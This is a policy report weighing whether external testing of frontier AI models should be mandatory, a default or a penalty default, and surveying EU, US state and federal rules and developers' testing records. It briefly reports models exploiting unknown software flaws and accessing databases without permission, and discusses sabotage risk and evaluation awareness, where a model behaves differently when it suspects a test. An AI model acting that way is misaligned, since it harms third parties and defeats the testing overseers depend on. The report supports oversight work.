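# Should External Evaluation of Frontier AI Models Be Mandatory, a Default, or a Penalty Default?

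## What is external evaluation, and what does it mean to make it a default?

External evaluation of an AI model is testing of its dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by a body that the model's developer does not own or control. A government that wants the most capable models tested this way can require it. It can instead make testing the default and let developers opt out by taking a recognised step. Or it can let developers go untested but put those that do at a disadvantage, in the hope that their choice will reveal some of what they know. Most of the vocabulary comes from lawyers and economists, who developed the theory behind these options for contracts well before anyone applied it to AI.

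### Who knows about the risks, and who bears them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Because the frontier moves, any definition needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. It uses capability rather than money or computing power because capability bears more directly on risk. Laws usually use training compute, the amount of computation used to make the model, which a developer can calculate before the model is tested.

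The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. The public normally uses a system, which RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, describes as the model built into a particular application with its own interface, data and safety filters. The difference matters to testers because a filter can hide a capability that the underlying model still has.

The dangers at issue are mostly large, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Some are no longer hypothetical. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reported that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have got into outside databases without permission.

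The developer knows more about these matters than anyone else. Its staff chose the training methods, work with the model before release, and can test it without safeguards. Outsiders mostly study what the developer has released. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from this material under what conditions a developer ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model handled questions about pathogens could help someone misuse it.

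Some of the information that external evaluators see is commercially sensitive. A recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave METR unusually wide access to private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

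The developer's advantage has limits, though. According to METR, much of the removed evidence was open to several readings, and researchers at both Anthropic and METR were quite uncertain how to interpret it. Even within a company, the people who carry out safety measures know things that the board, senior managers and many employees do not, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

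A developer whose model goes badly wrong will lose customers and perhaps lawsuits, but the harm may also fall on people who never used the model or heard of the company, such as patients of a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down or people who catch an engineered disease. Economists call the harm to these people an external cost. The developer decides whether to release the model but bears only part of the loss. Commercial pressure makes this worse, and Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to sign off early so that a product can ship on time.

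The developer's information advantage and the risk to people who aren't its customers would each be easier to handle alone. If the public knew what the developer knows, a regulator could prescribe the precautions. If all the harm fell on customers, they could refuse to buy without proof of safety. But most people at risk from frontier models don't have the developer's information and aren't customers who could refuse to buy.

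### Testing, compliance audits and evidence reviews

People often call any outside scrutiny of a developer "third-party assessment". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses the term for every arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The proposals it surveys range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve systems before release, and some would place outsiders inside the companies. To choose between a default and a mandate, it helps to distinguish three activities.

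External evaluation means that an outsider gets access to the model and runs its own experiments. It might set the model hacking tasks, ask for help with a weapon, or try to talk the model out of its safeguards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) tested publicly available models for the abilities that matter most to speeding up AI research. A tester who gets access before release, or to a version without filters, can learn things that no member of the public could.

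A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what a law or its own safety framework says. A safety framework is a document setting out how a developer will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level; twelve companies had published one by May 2025. An auditor can do much of the work without access to the model, using organisation charts, internal reports and interviews with staff, and Homewood and colleagues list the big accounting firms as possible auditors. They use the word "audit" mainly for legal duties and call the voluntary kind a "review", but the activity is much the same. Whether the framework is good enough is a separate question, which they call adequacy, since a developer can comply fully with a lax framework.

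In an evidence review, an outsider reads the developer's own tests and arguments and judges whether they support its conclusion. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried in particular about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be under test, because such a model may behave differently in tests than in use. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

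A reviewer can also disagree with the developer on a specific judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The developer largely decides what a reviewer can see, and sometimes what the reviewer can publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

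Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. The auditor asks whether the test took place and whether the right people signed off on it. The evidence reviewer asks whether the test, as the developer reports it, supports the claim that the model is safe to release. The tester questions the model directly. A weak test run on schedule would satisfy the auditor. A good reviewer would object to it, but someone would still have to run a better test to find out what the model can do.

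Writers do not always separate these activities. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, complains that people conflate them (with *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example), and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, instead groups assessments by purpose. Re-running a developer's test and reading its paperwork both count as "confirmation", while using an outsider's own methods counts as "robustness". It excludes checks of legal compliance. Some projects combine these activities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed private information on how those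 companies used and monitored them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies agreed with the White House in December 2026 to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. "Auditor" could mean someone who checks paperwork or someone who tests a model, so a government that wants testing should ask for it explicitly.

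### Defaults, mandates and the way out

A default rule applies unless those it covers take a recognised step to replace it. *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) gives the example of telemarketing in the United States, where telemarketers may call a household unless it signs up for do-not-call status. Calls are allowed by default, and households must opt in to protection. Legislators could instead have barred sales calls except to households that wanted them, which would have made protection the default and let households opt out. Households would have the same choices under either rule, and the outcome would differ only for those that never chose.

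The legal scholar Ian Ayres was mainly interested in the step people must take to leave a default. He calls the conditions for leaving the "altering rule". In the telephone example, it is whatever a household must do to sign up. An altering rule can be light, such as a phone call, or heavy, such as a signed form with reasons that the signer must renew every year. Legislators sometimes make leaving burdensome on purpose, so that only people who strongly want to leave will do so. Ayres calls the result a "sticky default" and places it between an ordinary default and a mandate. A mandate has no altering rule, because those it covers may not leave it at all. Contract theorists used to call such rules immutable.

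The simplest way to choose a default is to guess what most people would have wanted. To set a penalty default, the lawmaker instead picks something that a party does not want, so that the party has to reveal useful information to escape it.

### One developer under four regimes

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has finished a model and wants to release it on 1 March. Larkfield's own tests put the model just below the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protection against biological misuse. One of its teams thinks those tests were too easy, but nobody outside the company knows this. An outside evaluation might settle the question, but it would take six weeks.

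| Regime | What Larkfield must do | If it does nothing | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Nothing, as far as outside testing goes | It releases the model on 1 March | Whatever Larkfield chooses to publish |
| Opt-out default | Admit the evaluator, or file a notice that it declines | It may not release the model | The evaluator's findings, or the fact that Larkfield declined |
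| Penalty default | Admit the evaluator, or carry a legal burden | It may release the model, with the burden attached | The evaluator's findings, or the fact that Larkfield preferred the burden |
| Mandate | Admit the evaluator | It may not release the model | The evaluator's findings, as far as the law makes them public |

When companies are free to choose, the default is no external testing. If Larkfield stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a problem or just saving six weeks. Hiring an evaluator may not change that, because the two can agree to keep an awkward result private. METR let each company in its pilot withdraw for any reason, without any announcement, until the company had approved the use of its private information in the report.

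In the telephone example, a household gets the default by doing nothing. Under an opt-out default for evaluation, Larkfield could avoid being evaluated by doing nothing, because an evaluator can't test a model until the developer gives it access. The law therefore has to bar release until Larkfield either gives the evaluator access or files its opt-out notice. That looks much like a mandate, and the only difference is that Larkfield can file the notice instead of being evaluated. If a one-line notice is enough, Larkfield can send it and release on 1 March, and the public learns only that it declined. If the altering rule requires reasons and the company's own test results, the doubts about the biology tests may well become public.

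Under the penalty default, Larkfield bears a burden unless it has its model evaluated. The burden might be a presumption in court that Larkfield was careless if its model does serious harm, or the loss of a safe harbour, which protects those who meet stated conditions from some legal liability. If Larkfield were confident of the result, it would probably give up six weeks to avoid the burden. If it feared the result, it might prefer to accept the burden and skip evaluation. Economists call the outcome separating when safe and risky developers choose differently, because an onlooker can then infer something from the choice alone. When both kinds choose alike, the outcome is called pooling, and the choice is uninformative. A trivial burden could lead every developer to skip evaluation, while a very heavy one would lead them all to seek it.

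Under a mandate, developers can't choose whether to undergo external evaluation, so the public can't learn anything from that choice. The mandate's value then depends entirely on how good the evaluation is and how much of it reaches the public.

These ideas come from contract law, where a default fills a gap between two parties who have agreed to deal. If a buyer and a seller forget to settle who pays for a late delivery, the law supplies a term. They can replace it only if both consent, and a party asked to give up the usual term will want to know why, or will want a better price. The analogy to Larkfield is imperfect because the state sets the rule and Larkfield alone decides whether to leave it, while the harm may fall on people who agreed to nothing. Even the do-not-call list is closer to a contract, since the household that suffers the calls is the one that can stop them. Larkfield doesn't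 need the consent of the people it puts at risk, so the altering rule has to require it to answer the questions a wary buyer would have asked.

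## What do current laws and codes require, and what do they leave to choice?

None of the rules in force or under discussion at the end of 2026 fits any of Larkfield's four regimes exactly. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice normally accept external evaluation, with two exceptions. California and New York require developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but let them decide whether to involve any. Illinois will require an outside audit, but only of compliance. A bill in Congress would go further, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. No law in the EU or the United States unconditionally requires developers to let outsiders test each new frontier model before release.

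### The European Code and its two exits

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, but they need not use outside evaluators. A recital, which helps interpret the law but adds no duties, mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

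The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the role of external evaluators in Appendix 3.5. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory must always assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must complete the full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

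The appendix opens with the general rule that signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the signatories' own tests. The external tests must meet the same standards of rigour as the internal ones. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a developer might need external tests for cyberattacks but be exempt from them for manipulation.

A signatory may skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already counts as safe. Under Appendix 2, the reference model must have reached the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Finally,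 the signatory must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For a competitor's model, the signatory would need everything that a full assessment requires, including the model's parameters, so the reference will nearly always be one of the signatory's own models.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
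- On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

A signatory that is unsure must leave a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

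A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model should pass easily. A new flagship usually won't, because developers release flagships to improve on earlier models. It might still pass for a single risk such as manipulation if its relevant scores had not changed. The weak point is the reference model, which Appendix 2 does not require an outsider to have tested. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference model even if only its developer ever examined it. The signatory also makes the comparison itself.

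The other exemption is for a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator. To qualify, it must have started its search early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Since this is only an example, a signatory could argue that private enquiries were enough.

A signatory that uses this exception may still release the model, but it must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose that Larkfield had signed the Code, held its public call and received no suitable reply. Its biology test results were so close to the level that requires stronger safeguards that even a little extra uncertainty could put the model over it. Larkfield would then have to strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk. Going without an evaluator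 would make almost no difference to a developer whose model was far below the level. The rule therefore has the most effect on borderline models, where an outside test would also be most useful. But the Code sets no figure for the uncertainty, and a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to judge it small.

Appendix 3.5 also requires an evaluator to have significant expertise in the risk in question and experience of testing models. The evaluator must keep its own information secure and agree to protect any business secrets it sees. The signatory must give it adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough time and computing power. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate. Searching for an evaluator for 20 business days beforehand brings the total to eight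 weeks, although the signatory can search while the model is still in training. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, presumably because it could otherwise tune the model to the test. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

For the companies that have signed, Appendix 3.5 is a mandate with exemptions, not an opt-out default. One exemption depends on facts about the model and the other on the supply of evaluators, so a signatory that could find an evaluator but would rather do without one cannot opt out just by giving notice. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must also justify this in its report to the AI Office. Companies have a freer choice earlier, when they decide whether to sign.

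### Staying outside the Code

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets Article 55, although under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act, but they must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply, and they can expect more requests for information.

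This puts companies that stay out at some disadvantage, and in that respect the arrangement resembles a penalty default. But the disadvantage comes from rejecting the safety chapter as a whole, and external evaluation is only one appendix of it, so a company may refuse for reasons unrelated to fear of outside tests. Meta refused to sign any of the Code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Appendix 3.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in full. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. An observer could not infer from these decisions which company had the riskiest model.

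A company that hasn't signed the Code could try to rely on internal tests alone, because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Commission would decide whether the tests were adequate, and the EU's courts could review its decision.

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and may demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. A provider that refuses access faces a fine.

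The Commission's power under Article 92 applies whether or not a developer has signed the Code, and neither of the Code's exceptions is a defence against it. Evaluation is fully mandatory for any model the Commission selects. But the Commission must first decide to use the power, and a developer can release its model without waiting for that decision. Article 92 therefore works more like a power of inspection than a condition of release.

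The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. During that year, which has now ended, it had promised to treat signatories that had not implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

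### California and New York: disclosure without evaluation

American state laws follow a common pattern. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it close to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both put their main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the European threshold) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

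A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and report the extent of any third-party evaluators' involvement, but it does not have to involve them. A company could probably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff, although a regulator might argue that a framework that does not address third parties is incomplete.

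Both states therefore let developers choose whether to have external evaluation, but now require them to disclose what they chose. If Larkfield were large enough to be covered by these laws, it could release its model on 1 March without any outside test, but its report would have to disclose that there had been none. The public would learn how far outsiders took part, but not necessarily what they were allowed to see or how good their tests were. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-related material.

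Advocates of stricter rules had wanted more from the earlier laws in California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that third-party oversight was dropped from both. Private citizens cannot sue under either law. Each state's attorney general enforces its own, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

### Does the Illinois audit test models?

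The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same pattern but adds a duty to hire an auditor. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to none, with no house amendments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor begins a year later.

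Accounts of that duty differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) classifies the law as a "testing requirement". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the duty a compliance audit, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit of the developer's compliance.

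The statute supports the law firms' reading. Each year a large developer must retain a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and regularly summarize the risks of models in internal use. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The act entitles the auditor to "materials", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but it does not give the auditor a right to query the model or require the auditor to run any tests.

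Outside testing could still become mandatory indirectly, because the developer has to follow its own framework. If Larkfield's framework promised an outside biology test for every model, skipping the test would be a violation. A developer can avoid that risk by promising less, but it must publicly justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so observers would at least see it withdraw such a promise.

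An auditor can usually check compliance with the ban on false statements without testing the model. Testing might help establish whether the company understated the model's danger, but the ban excuses any statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor can therefore examine only what the company knew and how it reached its view, usually through documents and interviews.

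The Illinois law requires a compliance audit but lets the developer decide whether to have an external evaluation. The audit may still be very useful, since an auditor with unredacted documents can catch a company that skips its own tests. It would not help with tests that are too easy, as Larkfield's may be.

The sanctions are light for companies of this size. A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Since the law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act also doesn't make an audit a condition of releasing a model. A company that refused every year for five years would risk about $13 million in fines for the missing audits, as well as damage to its reputation.

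The act also lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules. Among other conditions, the federal text must require independent third-party audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated text, and Illinois will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does so. If it falls short of the federal standard, it also violates the Illinois act. The declaration is a light altering rule of the kind Ayres describes, but a developer that makes it must still be audited. No federal statute yet meets the conditions.

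### The federal bill and its licensed verifiers

The most likely candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set up two levels of outside scrutiny. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July 2026. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

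The lower level is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. That would cover a heavily funded young company whose sales were too small for the Illinois law. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the framework, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising little.

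The upper level is new and would apply to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). An official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

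This covers the question that a compliance audit leaves out, but the bill defines the IVO's task as a review and doesn't explicitly require external evaluation. Most of its provisions nevertheless encourage testing. The IVO would have access to systems and staff as well as documents. To get a licence, it would have to set out the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That risk would make an IVO reluctant to rely on the developer's own results, and it could subcontract the testing to specialists. Whether it had to test would depend on regulations that have not been written.

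The bill would make this mandatory for the largest developers, and they could not opt out by filing a notice. Like the European Code, the bill allows for a shortage of qualified outsiders. The duty would begin a year after the department first licensed an IVO with room for a client. Until then, developers would not have to retain an IVO, nor would they have to treat the lack of an outside evaluator as a reason for extra caution, as signatories of the Code must.

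The sanctions are much heavier than in Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90-day period on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.

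The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes this clause targets. If the bill passed as written, the Illinois audit might never take place.

The bill and the state laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model that falls outside the definition. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

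### Promises to the White House

Federal policy currently relies on voluntary participation. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which the government can spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, but developers decide whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). The public can see little of how this works in practice. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

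The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that oversees the rest.

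The outsider's task is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than external evaluation, because it doesn't include judging whether the controls are adequate. The outsider could also do it by inspecting logs and procedures, without attacking the model to test whether the monitoring detects it.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the omissions are plain from the accord's text.

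The deadline for hiring the auditors, 31 December 2026, comes from a White House statement of 3 December, reported by Reuters and carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement also sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for the controls. By then the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. On Stan's account of the timetable, the auditors are to be in place a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to check. They could use that month to plan, but they will have no agreed minimum to check against until it ends.

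Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump, who opposes federal legislation on the subject, called the accord "morally binding". A signatory can therefore break its commitments and face only the reactions of customers, investors and the president. Unlike the European Code, the accord covers Meta, which signed it.

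### The rules side by side

The table covers only the rules on outside scrutiny. "Does nothing" means that the developer releases a model without involving any outsider or seeking to be excused from doing so.

| Instrument and design | Who is covered | If the developer does nothing | Exits | Sanction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5: mandate with exemptions, inside a voluntary code | Signatories with models in the AI Act's highest-risk class (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | It breaks the Code and must defend its compliance with the AI Act | Similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator found after an early search; not signing | None under the Code itself; for breach of the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code published July 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
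| EU AI Act, Article 92: evaluation on demand | All providers of general-purpose models, signatories or not | It may release; the Commission can demand access | None once the Commission demands access | Same maximum fine | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53: free choice with disclosure | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue | It must report that no outsider took part | None from disclosure | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
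| New York RAISE Act: free choice with disclosure | Much the same | Much the same | None from disclosure | Up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: mandate for a compliance audit; free choice on testing | Much the same | It must report that no outsider took part, and is in breach if it has no annual audit | An equivalent federal regime, once one exists | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
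| FRONTIER Act, lower level: mandate for a compliance audit | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | It is in breach if it has no annual audit | None for a developer that prefers not to | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill in committee; would start a year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, upper level: mandate for a review of adequacy | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | It is in breach if it has no licensed verifier | None, but no duty until a verifier is available | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill in committee; would start a year after the first suitable licence |
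| June 2026 executive order: free choice, with the government as examiner | Developers of the most advanced models that volunteer | It may release | None needed | None for declining | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| White House accord: voluntary promise of an outside check on controls | Six signatories | It breaks its promise | None stated | None announced | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

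## What have developers done when external evaluation was voluntary?

Four of nine leading developers have named outside organisations that tested their flagship model before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies twice a year. For this edition, its staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents, such as the system cards that developers publish with new models, and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

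The European Code partly constrained this choice for developers that had signed it. But signing does not explain which developers used external testers. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and named no testers for Grok 4.1, while Meta refused to sign and named eight organisations for Muse Spark.

The table compares these results with those in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from late 2025. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

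| Developer and model | Outsiders named | Risks covered | Who publishes the findings | Late 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Cyberattacks, misalignment | Anthropic summarises; evaluators may publish after its review | Two named |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Seven, including the British and American government institutes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception, weak safeguards | OpenAI prints excerpts; evaluators may publish after its review | Nine named |
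| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Google summarises | Used, but not named |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, weak safeguards | Meta summarises some; terms unknown | No mention |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | | | Used, but not named |
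| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | | | A Chinese state academy |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | | | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | | | No mention |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None | | | Not graded |

The number of outside testers a developer names is a poor guide to the amount of testing. Four of Meta's eight worked on biosecurity, but their tasks ranged from modelling threats to checking results, so they may not have run four separate tests. Anthropic's single tester examined two quite different risks and could read the model's reasoning, but the institute lists no outside biology test for Claude Opus 4.7. Gaps in testing can also result from an evaluator's decision. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to test it directly because it lacked capacity and was already working on a broader project with OpenAI.

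External testing before release can still be late or short. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testers finished after many of its own teams had begun using the model, whereas Meta's finished before that point. At OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access any evaluator had was between two and three weeks, less than the 20 business days the European Code considers appropriate for most tests.

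Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, and the same few outside organisations appear across developers. Independent reviews of developers' own safety tests are rarer still. The Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine flagship models, although METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model.

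The public learns about most outside tests from the developer. Google and OpenAI have the final say over what their model cards and system cards, respectively, report about these tests. OpenAI's evaluators also need its approval to publish anything about the period before release, but they can freely publish tests they run on the released model. This review does not necessarily distort the results. METR published one such report and stated that OpenAI's comments had not changed its conclusions. The government institutes themselves sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

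### What the safety frameworks promise

Developers have firmly committed to little of this testing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion was whether outsiders would replicate the company's capability tests. Anthropic scored highest at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, and both kept the decision for themselves. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help design the tests. All twelve scored zero for committing to let evaluators report independently and without suppression.

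Some companies were more willing to promise compliance audits. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audit for committing to annual checks that it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for committing to roughly annual reviews that cover only procedure.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on external testing were still loosely worded in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy of using external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's of using them "when available and feasible".

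Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, but companies can do more than they put in writing. OpenAI scored 25% yet brought in seven organisations to test GPT-5.5, and Meta, which scored no higher, went from no reported testers to eight. But a developer that does more than it promised can stop without breaking a commitment. Z.ai reported an outside test of its model in late 2025 but told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none for its next model. xAI reported outside testers in 2025, then named none for Grok 4.1 and did not answer the 2026 survey, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped the testing or only stopped reporting it.

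### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

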